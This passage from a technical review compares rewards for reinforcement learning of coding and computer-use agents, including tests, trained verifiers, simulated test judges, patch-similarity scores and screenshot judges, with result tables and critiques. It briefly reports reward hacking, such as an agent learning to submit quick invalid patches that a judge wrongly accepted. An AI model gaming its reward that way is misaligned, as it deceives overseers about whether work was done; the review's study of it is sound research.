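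Shum and colleagues attribute the slow start of the tests-only run to sparse rewards and its plateau partly to faulty tests. Sparsity would matter mainly on hard tasks. If the policy's success rate on a task is 5%, all 16 rollouts fail 44% of the time, but if it is 20%, they all fail only 3% of the time. The explanation depends on how many very hard tasks remained after filtering. For the verifier-only run, they suggest that the verifier's errors limited progress in the later stages. This is consistent with the policy learning to produce patches that the verifier wrongly accepts, as often happens with judged rewards. However, a verifier that couldn't distinguish good patches from nearly good ones would produce a similar curve.

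They also tested the four agents on other benchmarks. SWE-bench Live uses recent issues, SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench mini cover several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
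| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The agents trained on SWE-RM alone and on tests alone scored almost the same. The largest gap was 1.3 points, and the 0.4-point gap on SWE-bench Live is about one task in 300. Training on the verifier instead of tests therefore lowered performance on unfamiliar tasks little, if at all, even though the verifier-only run had converged lower on SWE-bench Verified. The hybrid agent beat the tests-only agent by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four benchmarks, but these four results are not independent because they come from the same two trained agents.

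The agent trained with the poorly calibrated verifier scored 8 to 15 points below the tests-only agent. This verifier was a different model from verifiers A and B and was trained on only 5,000 trajectories from one dataset, with two failures for every success. Shum and colleagues say that it was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best attempt but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. The result shows that a bad verifier can make training much less effective, but the verifiers differed in too many ways to tell which flaw was responsible. The table also omits the starting model, so it doesn't show whether this reward made the agent worse or just failed to improve it.

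SWE-RM still needed tests to label its training data, and much of that data came from the two datasets on which the policy later trained. The verifier-only run therefore shows that a model can replace tests on tasks similar to those it was trained on. A stricter experiment would train the policy on repositories that were not in the verifier's training data.

### Simulating the test run

Even in the verifier-only run, the agent worked in a container where it could run the repository's code. Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid containers because they take a lot of storage and computing power, and many repositories fail to build in them. Their system, SWE-World, uses an ordinary file system for browsing and editing. A language model predicts the output of any program the agent runs, and a second language model simulates the tests when the agent submits its patch.

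This second model reads the issue, the agent's patch, the test code and a reference patch that fixes the bug. It reasons through how the tests would run, writes a test report and gives a reward of 0 or 1. The reward imitates a programmatic one, but it is a judged reward because no test runs.

To train this judge, Sun and colleagues recorded real test results for 21,000 attempts, half of them successes. A larger model saw each result and wrote reasoning that led to it, without revealing that it knew the answer. The judge learned to produce both the reasoning and the result. They then compared two sizes of the trained judge with two general models that had only a prompt, checking all four against real test results. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures for accuracy, precision and recall. D is again the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted.

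| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 74.0% | 89.1% | 44% | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 76.8% | 83.6% | 31% | 0.52 |
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 75.4% | 77.0% | 27% | 0.50 |
| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 80.7% | 27% | 0.53 |

The prompted GLM-4.7 was about as good as the trained judges. Even with access to the tests and a correct patch, all four misjudged about a quarter of the attempts, so predicting a test run from the code alone is hard.

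Sun and colleagues used the smaller trained judge as the reward for reinforcement learning. Each update used 32 problems with four rollouts each, and rollouts that ended without a submission received half the reward. On SWE-bench Verified, graded with real tests, a 4-billion-parameter agent improved from 25.6% after supervised training to 30.0%, and a 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 52.0% to 55.0%.

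These gains show that the simulated reward carried a useful signal, but not how it compares with real tests, because Sun and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning on their agents with real execution. They could have done so, since the three public datasets used for this stage all come with working containers. To isolate the effect of the reward, both runs would also have had to execute commands the same way, because a fixed agent resolved 68.4% of issues in real containers but only 55.2% when the 32-billion-parameter simulator supplied the outputs.

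The paper does compare real and simulated execution for supervised training. Sun and colleagues had the same expert agents produce 5,700 trajectories in containers and 5,700 in SWE-World, then fine-tuned a model on each set. The model trained on container trajectories resolved 51.4% of issues, and the one trained on SWE-World trajectories resolved 52.2%, a difference of four issues. This suggests that simulated execution can produce good examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy keeps changing in response to the reward and can learn to exploit errors in it.

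Sun and colleagues also write that their agents "significantly outperform" ones trained with real execution, citing FrogBoss-32B, which resolved 54.6%. Their margin over FrogBoss-32B is two issues, and the two systems differ in training data and agent software, so the comparison is not controlled.

Sun and colleagues also trained an agent with a version of the judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 steps, trajectories became much shorter, and the agent submitted quick, invalid patches that the judge accepted. In a separate test with 4,000 training examples, the judge was 57.8% accurate without reasoning and 71.2% accurate with it. The run with the reasoning judge stayed stable, although that judge also accepted more than a quarter of failures.

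### Adding a judge to the tests

Other researchers have kept the tests and used a judge to distinguish between attempts with the same result. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, used the policy itself as the judge. After eight attempts at a task, the policy compares pairs of failed attempts and says which made more progress, and whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. A statistical model then finds a score for each attempt that best explains these choices, where the probability that attempt i beats attempt j is

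$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A further step turns the scores into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15 that add up to zero. Successful attempts keep their reward of 1.

Wu and colleagues also calculate advantages differently from Shum and colleagues. They subtract the average reward of the other attempts but don't divide by the standard deviation. When all eight attempts fail, the best one can get an advantage of at most 0.17, compared with 1 for a lone success. Their judge therefore has much less influence than SWE-RM does in the hybrid reward, where normalization can make a small difference between failures as large as the difference between success and failure.

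They trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with and without these extra rewards on 4,578 tasks. The added rewards improved the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Scores also rose on SWE-bench Live, by 0.9 to 1.8 points, and on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

A control run with random rewards of the same size scored 30.9%, compared with 31.0% for tests alone and 33.2% with the judge. Merely breaking ties between failures therefore didn't help, so the judge's rankings must have carried useful information. The judge's comparisons made training take about 20% longer, but the extra time doesn't easily explain the gain, because the smaller model scored 33.2% after 270 steps with the judge and 32.1% after 400 steps with tests alone.

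On 200 pairs sampled every 10 steps, the judge's choices agreed with those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, with an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7, where random choices would score about 0.5. Later in training, agreement fell somewhat. A weak judge can apparently still help when tests determine the main reward and the judge's contribution stays small. In preliminary trials, Wu and colleagues also had the judge score each attempt against a rubric or rank the whole group at once, but neither gave a clear improvement.

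*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to choose training examples for supervised fine-tuning rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning. In one version, the agent proposes three or five actions at each step, and a prompted judge picks one using a rubric that covers workflow, information gained, planning and errors. In another, the judge compares segments of five or seven steps. A trajectory enters the training set only if its final patch passes the tests. The baseline selects trajectories using the tests alone, and both training sets contain 500 trajectories.

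The judge, Seed-1.6-thinking, could resolve 43% of SWE-bench Verified itself, while the agent started at 28%. The judge could therefore have passed on some of its own skill by choosing the agent's actions. To check this, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that started at 48%. The judge still improved the agent, while selection by tests alone made it slightly worse. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified from all three studies.

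| Study and agent | Tests only | Tests and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.8% | 54.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, weaker 36B agent | 36.6% | 39.3–42.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, stronger 36B agent | 46.8% | 50.6% |

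Using a judge gave better results than tests alone in every row, across different models and ways of using the judge. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues trained an agent on the judge alone, so their results don't show whether a judge could replace tests.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that training with a rubric-based judge raised the rate of completed patches on SWE-bench by 17.5% over a baseline. A patch counts as completed if it isn't empty and doesn't cause an execution error, even if it doesn't fix the bug. The paper used this measure instead of the rate of resolved issues because few of the models' patches were correct.

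*Orchard* (2026) uses a rubric that bases 85% of the score on how well the agent tests its own work, for example whether a wrong patch would fail the agent's tests. The judge's scores rose during training, but training on a score normally raises it, so an independent check is needed to show whether the agents also fixed more bugs.

The judges used by Wu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues had access to the reference patch, but the agents didn't. The gains may therefore come partly from information about the correct solution that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't contain, and neither study separates this effect from the value of judging the agent's behavior. SWE-RM receives only the trajectory and the agent's own patch, so access to the reference patch can't explain the hybrid reward's 3-point gain.

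## Similarity to the reference patch as a reward

Some of the judges in the previous section could read the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers merged. The reward can also be based entirely on similarity to this patch. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on past GitHub issues and rewarded each patch for resembling the developers' patch. They computed the reward without running tests or having a model judge the patches.

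### Scoring two short patches

The policy receives an issue and the full contents of the relevant files. It reasons about the problem and writes its edits, and a program converts them into a patch. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is malformed} \\ \dfrac{2M}{T} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity score, 2M/T, comes from a comparison tool in Python's standard library. Python's *4.4.1 SequenceMatcher Objects* defines T as the total number of elements in the two sequences and M as the number of matches. The elements can be characters or whole lines. The tool finds the longest run that both sequences share, then repeats the search on each side of it. Identical patches score 1, and patches with nothing in common score 0. In the published code, facebookresearch's *SWE-RL* (2025), the comparison covers only the changes, not the whole files.

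Suppose a Python function should return the last item of a list but ends with `return items[0]`, which returns the first. The developers replaced this line with `return items[-1]`, which returns the last. The table compares two other replacements with theirs, character by character.

| New line | What it does | M | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return items[len(items) - 1]` | Returns the last item (correct) | 16 | 44 | 0.73 |
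| `return items[1]` | Returns the second item (wrong) | 15 | 31 | 0.97 |

Both lines share `return items[` (13 characters) with the developers' line. The wrong line also shares `1]`, so it scores 2 × 15/31 = 0.97. The correct line contains every character of the developers' line, but its 12 extra characters increase T, so it scores only 2 × 16/44 = 0.73. A full patch would also contain the deleted line, which would raise both scores but leave the wrong patch ahead.

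If a group contained only these two attempts, group normalization would give the wrong patch an advantage of 1 and the correct patch −1. A test on a list of three items would reverse these advantages. A test on a list of two items would accept both patches, since the second item is also the last.

The policy never sees the reference patch, so it has to predict what the developers wrote. That often requires understanding the bug, which is probably why the reward works, but the reward also encourages the policy to guess the developers' style.

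### Partial credit and exact matches

Wei and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match with the developers' patch, 0 for any other well-formed patch and −1 for malformed output. They then gave each version the files that needed editing and took one answer for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The version trained on continuous similarity fixed 34.8% of the issues, and the one trained on exact matches fixed 29.0%.

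Both models wrote well-formed edits about 95% of the time, so formatting doesn't explain the difference. The average exact-match reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real fixes vary so much that the policy rarely matched one exactly. Groups of well-formed patches in which none matched therefore gave no update.

Both rewards compare the model's patch with the same reference patch, and they differ only in whether they give partial credit. The 5.8-point gap therefore suggests how much partial credit alone can matter, which is relevant to any comparison between a graded judge and a pass-or-fail test. It doesn't show how a similarity reward compares with a test-based reward, because neither model trained on test results.

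The model also wasn't trained as an agent. During training, it wrote a single response to each issue and never opened a file, ran a command or received test results. Its best-known result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, comes from Agentless Mini, a fixed pipeline in which the model picks the files to edit and writes several candidate patches, and generated tests help choose among them. Shum and colleagues contrast such pipelines with agents that work in a sandbox over many turns. A similarity reward could score an agent's final patch too, but the SWE-RL experiments don't show whether it would teach an agent to search a repository or check its own work.

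### Asking a model whether two patches are similar

A model may recognize that two differently written patches do the same thing. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used this idea to train NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also trained single responses for a fixed pipeline, with reinforcement learning applied only to the step that writes the repair. Their reward is

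$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch matches the reference exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if it leaves the code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if a program cannot parse it} \\ P(\text{YES}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here P(YES) is the probability that another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, outputs "yes" when asked whether the patch is semantically similar to the reference, so the reward is judged in most cases. Unlike SWE-RM, Kimi-Dev-72B is given the reference patch.

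Without the rule for unchanged code, text similarity could reward an agent for leaving the fault in place. In the example above, the original faulty line would score 0.90 against the developers' line, well above the correct alternative.

A good judge should accept `items[len(items) - 1]` and reject `items[1]`. It may still reject a valid fix that changes a different function or solves the problem another way, because it assesses similarity to the reference rather than correctness.

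Wang and colleagues compared text similarity with the judge's score by training the same 14-billion-parameter model with each as the reward. In some runs they also set every score below 0.5 to zero, to remove unreliable credit for patches that barely resembled the reference. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, once with the correct files supplied and once with four files that a search step had chosen. The table gives the share of issues fixed, averaged over four attempts.

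| Training reward | Correct files supplied | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judge's similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judge's similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge's score works better. It was ahead in both settings, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 points, or at most about five issues in 500. The results were less consistent for the share of issues that a model fixed at least once in four attempts. On that measure, the judge's score was ahead by 1.6 to 2.4 points without the cutoff, but text similarity was ahead by 1.0 point with the cutoff and the correct files supplied.

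In another experiment, they kept the judge's reward and varied the maximum length of the training prompts between 16,000 and 40,000 tokens. Scores ranged from 42.8% to 44.1% with the correct files and from 41.5% to 42.7% with files found by search, and the 40,000-token limit gave the lowest score in both settings. Changing the prompt length therefore moved the scores at least as much as switching from text similarity to a judge. Either reward gave most of the improvement over the starting model.

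They also infer from the cutoff that low text-similarity scores are unreliable, while low scores from the judge are still informative. The cutoff raised the text-similarity results by 0.2 and 0.4 points and lowered the judge's results by 0.1 and 0.2. These effects are too small to support the claim.

The software engineering stage of the full training recipe used the judge's reward without the cutoff and raised the final models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 3.5 to 5.6 points. The largest model reached 43.1%. Wang and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 42.2% reached by DeepSWE-32B, a larger agent trained with test results as the reward. The two systems also differ in starting model, earlier training and pipeline, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better.

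### The savings and their price

A similarity reward needs only an issue, the original code and the merged fix, so nobody has to install the project's dependencies, keep a container running or find out why a test fails at random. Wang and colleagues write that the work of managing containers had limited earlier training sets to around 10,000 tasks. Their own supervised training used 127,000 examples of repairs, although several may come from the same task. They also selected these examples by text similarity, so a repair could enter the set without anyone running it.

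The savings apply mainly to training. The developers still need tests to measure how many bugs the model fixes, and they may need them to choose among its patches. The largest Nemotron-Cascade model reached 53.8% when a program ran existing and newly generated tests on its candidate patches and picked the best. Using a judge also reduces the savings, because a 72-billion-parameter model has to assess most patches.

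The main drawback is that the reward can penalize valid alternative fixes. A project's developers may have chosen their fix for reasons the issue doesn't mention, such as a naming convention or a plan to reorganize the code. The policy then loses reward when its patch doesn't reflect those reasons. Like a faulty test, the text score repeats its error every time the policy writes the same patch.

Similarity can also distort the choice of training tasks. To find harder tasks for reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-0528 write eight responses per task. They kept tasks where fewer than four responses scored above 0.5 for similarity to the reference patch but at least one scored above zero. A task with many valid solutions could look hard by this measure even if the model solved it every time. The filter may therefore favor tasks where similarity is a poor measure of correctness.

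*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey published in 2026, recommends test execution as the main reward when running tests takes few resources, with similarity as an additional signal when successes are rare. Where no one can run the code, similarity can serve as a substitute reward, but the survey warns against treating it as evidence that a patch is correct.

### The return to tests

Later systems have mostly gone back to running code. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) kept a fixed pipeline but replaced text similarity with execution results, arguing that this reduces shortcuts and improves solutions. Its model resolved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.0% for SWE-RL. The models and their earlier training also differ, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward. Nemotron-Cascade later used Kimi-Dev to judge similarity, so the judge's training had already drawn on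 test results.

Other developers changed both the reward and how the model works on a task. Together AI trained DeepSWE as an agent that can run shell commands, search, edit files and submit its work. Each task has its own container, and the agent receives a reward only for the outcome. NVIDIA has also moved beyond training on single responses. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate training stage for complete software tasks, which take longer to attempt and need more context.

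Meta's *CWM* (2025) keeps similarity as partial credit for a multi-step agent. A patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes the hidden tests. If it fails, it gets 0 when its similarity to the reference patch is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. Under this rule, the correct alternative in the example would get 1 and the wrong near-copy 0, provided the tests use a list with more than two items.

Partial credit also lets the policy learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Suppose one of eight failed patches resembles the reference and earns 0, while the others earn −1. Its reward is 0.875 above the group's average. If that patch had instead succeeded and earned 1, its reward would be 1.75 above the average, so the push toward the similar but failed patch is half as strong before any rescaling. *CWM* reports that rewarding similarity helped in an early experiment but gives no figures.

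Developers have also tried to get around the shortage of tests and containers. *CodeMidas* (2026) generates tests for its training tasks and rewards the agent for passing them. With the simulated tests of Sun and colleagues, a fix that doesn't resemble the reference patch can earn full reward if the judge correctly predicts that it would pass.

No known experiment compares text similarity, a model's judgment of similarity and test execution as rewards for the same agent. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they used only the first two, and their model writes single responses instead of working as an agent. They could have added a run rewarded by test results for at least some of their tasks, because one of their data sources was SWE-rebench, which Shum and colleagues used to train an agent with that reward.

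## Desktop agents trained on built-in checks and on judges

Developers who train desktop agents mostly use the benchmarks' own scripts as the reward. According to *OS-Helix*, they usually leave out scores from vision-language models because those scores are brittle. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. It tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 human-labeled trajectories. The most accurate judge was right 89.7% of the time, and in two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. In a pilot study, even the best judges disagreed with the benchmarks' own checks on about a quarter of desktop attempts.

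In a July 2026 paper, Wan and colleagues compared training the same agents on OSWorld's native rules with training them on three judges, including their own, SeekJudge.

### How SeekJudge scores an attempt

SeekJudge divides judging among four components. Condense records what each action changed, Ground identifies the element each click hit, and Seek uses the resulting text timeline to select screenshots for Analyze to examine.

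Suppose an agent has to turn a slide's background blue and takes 12 steps. The timeline might show that the agent opened the background dialog at step 7 and closed it at step 9, but not which color it chose. Seek then selects the screenshot from step 8 and sends it to Analyze with a question about which color is highlighted. Analyze receives only that screenshot and question, and answers in words.

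No component of SeekJudge reads more than two images at a time. For an attempt with 52 screenshots, its largest single request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 and 80,000 for the other two judges in the experiment. Condense and Ground can also run while the desktop is carrying out the agent's next actions. This overlap cut the overhead in each round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

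All four components run on one 9-billion-parameter model. Wan and colleagues trained it to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.0-Flash, which had judged attempts at 10,905 tasks in the same way. None of these tasks came from OSWorld.

SeekJudge rates each attempt from 0 to 100 on seven scales. Two rate whether the goal is impossible or ambiguous. The training reward omits them because they don't help distinguish attempts at the same task. The other five cover exploration, wasted steps, progress, and the strength of the evidence for success and for failure. A small regression model turns these five ratings into a trajectory score between 0 and 1. Wan and colleagues fitted this model to the labels that OSWorld's rules gave to about 1,000 attempts by untrained agents. The judge therefore learned a little from the rules it was meant to replace, although a version fitted without these attempts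 also beat the rules in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

The judge also puts every step into one of nine classes, which are worth between −0.15 and 0.15. Completing a subgoal earns 0.15, undoing a mistake earns 0.05, pointlessly repeating an action costs 0.05, and falsely claiming to have finished costs 0.15. The reward for attempt i is

$$R_i = S_i + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} s_{i,k}$$

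where S_i is the trajectory score, N_i is the number of steps, and s_{i,k} is the value of step k.

The step values change the reward only slightly, but they can determine the update when the trajectory scores are close. Suppose eight ten-step attempts all fail with a trajectory score of 0.20. One completes a subgoal, which raises its reward to 0.23, and another ends with a false claim, which lowers its reward to 0.17. If all other steps are neutral, group normalization gives these two attempts advantages of 2 and −2. A script that returned 0 for all eight attempts would have produced no update.

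### The two other judges

In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) built CUAJudge to train agents on applications for which nobody had written tasks or checks. CUAJudge lists the requirements in the instruction, picks out the important screenshots, and compares the state of the environment before and after the attempt. It then decides whether the agent met each requirement, citing the screenshots and actions that support each decision, and returns a single pass or fail. It agreed with OSWorld's rule-based checks on 87.5% of 1,444 trajectories.

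*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attempt into milestones. One component selects the milestones, and a second checks each of them against the screenshots before and after the relevant step. A third looks for missing milestones and lax criteria and can send the list back for revision. The last component reads the whole exchange and gives a pass or fail. Li and colleagues made the third component deliberately critical because they consider false positives especially harmful in training. In their tests with a large Qwen model, the third component raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%.

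Wan and colleagues tested all three judges on trajectories that the source benchmarks' own rules had labeled, about half of them as successes and the rest as failures. The table shows the shares of successes and failures that each judge accepted, calculated from that split and the judge's precision and recall. D is the difference between the two shares.

| Judge | Underlying model | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | D |
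|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 85% | 14% | 0.71 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 78% | 8% | 0.70 |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 8% | 0.55 |

By this measure, SeekJudge and CUAJudge are about equally informative when they output only pass or fail. OS-Themis is the strictest judge and rejects more than a third of successes, so a group with a single success will often produce no useful update.

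### Results on held-out tasks

Wan and colleagues trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. They trained a separate policy for each combination of agent, reward and task group, which made 24 policies from four rewards and three groups of tasks. The Chrome browser group had 23 training tasks and 23 separate test tasks, the group for the presentation program Impress had 24 and 23, and the operating system group had 12 and 12. Each policy trained for 75 GRPO steps, with eight rollouts on each of eight tasks per step, for a total of 4,800 attempts.

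Every 15 training steps, the researchers ran the policy three times on the test tasks and scored it with OSWorld's rules. The test results in the table are averages over all five checkpoints, so they reflect the agent's performance during training rather than at the end. The last column gives the success rate on the training tasks, also scored with OSWorld's rules. All figures are percentages.

| Agent and reward | Chrome, test | Impress, test | Operating system, test | Average, test | Average, training |
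|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, rules | 12.8 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 46.6 |
| UI-TARS, CUAJudge | 13.9 | 33.5 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 37.7 |
| UI-TARS, OS-Themis | 10.1 | 32.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| UI-TARS, SeekJudge | 16.2 | 38.8 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen, rules | 14.5 | 49.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen, CUAJudge | 14.2 | 40.6 | 20.6 | 25.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen, OS-Themis | 11.0 | 40.9 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 42.8 |
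| Qwen, SeekJudge | 20.6 | 50.1 | 24.2 | 31.6 | 48.9 |

Training on SeekJudge gave the best average for both agents. It beat training on the rules by 5.1 points with UI-TARS and by 1.5 points with Qwen. These gains are small. Out of 58 test tasks, UI-TARS completed about three more on average, and Qwen about one more. The exception was Qwen on the 12 operating-system tasks, where training on the rules scored 2.5 points higher, a difference of less than a third of a task.

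The other judges did not show the same advantage. CUAJudge beat the rules by 1.6 points with UI-TARS but fell short of them by 5.0 with Qwen, and OS-Themis did worse than the rules with both agents. Replacing the rules with a judge can therefore help or hurt, depending on the judge. The share of correct verdicts doesn't explain why SeekJudge did so much better than CUAJudge, at least if CUAJudge used GPT-5-mini during training as well. One possible reason is that SeekJudge gives graded scores. Another is that CUAJudge increasingly passed attempts by Qwen that the rules failed.

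### Why the ranking changed between training and test tasks

With either model, the agents trained on rules did best on the training tasks, beating those trained on SeekJudge by more than 7 points. This is unsurprising because the same rules supplied their reward and measured their success. But the agents trained on SeekJudge did better on new tasks, even though the rules also measured success there.

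The training and test columns are not directly comparable. During training, agents could take at most 15 actions and chose them with some randomness. In the tests, they could take up to 25 and always chose the most probable one. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Qwen trained on rules scored 49.3% on the Impress test tasks but 43.8% on the Impress training tasks. The change in the order of the rewards needs explaining, and the size of the gap between the two columns does little to explain it.

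Overfitting is an obvious possible explanation. In 75 steps, each Chrome or Impress task came up about 25 times and each operating-system task about 50 times, which amounts to 200 to 400 attempts per task. With that much practice, a policy can memorize which menu contains the setting a particular task asks for. It gets the same reward from the rules for doing this as for learning a skill that works on other tasks.

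Xue and colleagues saw signs of overfitting with a much larger set of tasks. They trained UI-TARS on 256 generated Impress tasks, using CUAJudge as the reward. Its success rate on benchmark tasks fell from 34.2% after 75 steps to 32.6% after 225. When they generated new tasks every 75 steps, adapted to what the agent could already do, the success rate reached 40.7%. Because the reward came from a judge, the experiment shows that judged rewards don't prevent overfitting, but it isn't evidence that agents trained with rule-based rewards would overfit more.

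Overfitting also doesn't fit well with Wan and colleagues' results during training. Test success under the rules rose steadily across the five checkpoints, whereas harmful overfitting would normally make it fall at some point. SeekJudge was already ahead at the first checkpoint, when the policy had trained on each Chrome task only about five times. And if a looser fit to the training tasks were enough to improve results on new ones, CUAJudge and OS-Themis should also have helped Qwen, but both judges lowered its success on training and test tasks.

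A weaker form of the explanation is more plausible: agents trained with the rules learned a lot that helped only on the training tasks, but they did not get worse at other tasks. UI-TARS succeeded on 46.6% of training attempts with the rules and 17.6% with OS-Themis, a gap of 29 points, but its results on new test tasks differed by only 0.4 points between the two rewards.

Training with SeekJudge may have led to more transferable skills because its feedback is richer. The rules provide no training signal when all eight attempts at a task have the same result, so most of their signal comes from tasks of medium difficulty, and a set of two dozen tasks may contain few of those. SeekJudge can still rank attempts that have the same result. Some of its step classes also describe habits that help in any application, such as undoing a mistake or not repeating a click that did nothing.

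The different step limits in training and testing may have added to this advantage. Training stops the agent after 15 actions. If it is on the right path but hasn't finished by then, it usually gets no reward from the rules, while SeekJudge can reward its progress. In the test, the agent has ten more actions in which to finish. SeekJudge's lead might therefore shrink if training and testing used the same limit.

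Richer feedback fits SeekJudge's early lead better than overfitting does, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a version of SeekJudge that gave only a pass or fail also beat the rule-based rewards. Wan and colleagues tried that version in only one setting, UI-TARS on Impress.

Faulty rules could account for some of the remainder. Wan and colleagues had Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, judge about 1,000 trajectories and found 71 on which it disagreed with the benchmark's rule. A person who didn't know which verdict was which sided with Codex on 48 of the 71. Rules that are wrong about 5% of the time would do limited damage on average, but the errors probably cluster in particular tasks. In a training set of 12 tasks, one script that rejects correct solutions makes a twelfth of the set useless or harmful.

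Chance is the remaining possible explanation for SeekJudge's lead over the rules, which averaged 3.3 points across the six combinations of agent and task group. That average is about 2.9 times the standard error that Wan and colleagues estimated from a few repeated runs, so luck in individual training runs is unlikely to explain the whole lead, although it could explain Qwen's lead taken by itself. The estimate doesn't cover luck in the choice of tasks, because the repeated runs used the same tasks. The average also depends heavily on UI-TARS in Impress, where the lead was 8.4 points, and falls to 2.3 without that combination.

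The evidence suggests that a good judge can replace OSWorld's rules in training without visibly reducing performance on new tasks. It is less certain that the judge is better than the rules, and the experiment doesn't isolate a reason why it would be.

### The claim to be first and later experiments

Wan and colleagues describe SeekJudge as, to their knowledge, the first model-based reward to match or surpass native rules in online reinforcement learning. That claim may be right for agents that operate a graphical interface, but in software engineering, Shum and colleagues' verifier had already done about as well as tests did on four benchmarks.

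Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later used SeekJudge differently in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, keeping the outcome reward and adding a judge's scores for individual steps. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. One run used step scores from SeekJudge. Another used their own judge, which divides the attempt into subgoals and multiplies each step's score by its subgoal's score. A well-executed step that scores 0.8 therefore earns only 0.16 if its subgoal scores 0.2. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

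| Training reward | Chrome | Impress | Calc | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Outcome only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Outcome and SeekJudge's step scores | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| Outcome and subgoal-based step scores | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

The outcome reward alone produced most of the improvement, and SeekJudge's step scores added 1.0 point. Every trained agent still received the outcome reward, so this does not replicate Wan and colleagues' result. The comparison also leaves out SeekJudge's trajectory score, and Wan and colleagues had found no consistent gain from giving each step its own reward. Shang and colleagues describe no separate set of test tasks, so the figures may partly reflect practice on the test tasks.

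Larger training sets would help show whether the agents trained on rules did worse because they had too few tasks. *CUA-Lite* (2026) trained an agent with GRPO on 814 generated tasks in LibreOffice apps, including Impress and Calc, and raised its score on 117 OSWorld tasks from 32.8 to 38.6. An earlier attempt with a different training set had not improved results on held-out tasks, so the choice of tasks matters as well as their number. If agents trained on rules with hundreds of suitable tasks still did worse than SeekJudge, memorization would be a much less likely explanation.

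## Web and mobile agents trained on judges

OSWorld's tasks run in virtual machines, so researchers can inspect the machine's state after an agent finishes and can choose between a script and a judge. They don't have this access to a live website. Suppose an agent has to find a shop's cheapest waterproof hiking boots in size 42. The correct answer changes with the shop's prices and stock, so a stored answer soon goes out of date. If the agent also has to put the boots in the cart, a script could read the cart page, but it might break when the shop redesigns its site. Developers who train agents on live sites therefore mostly use judges.

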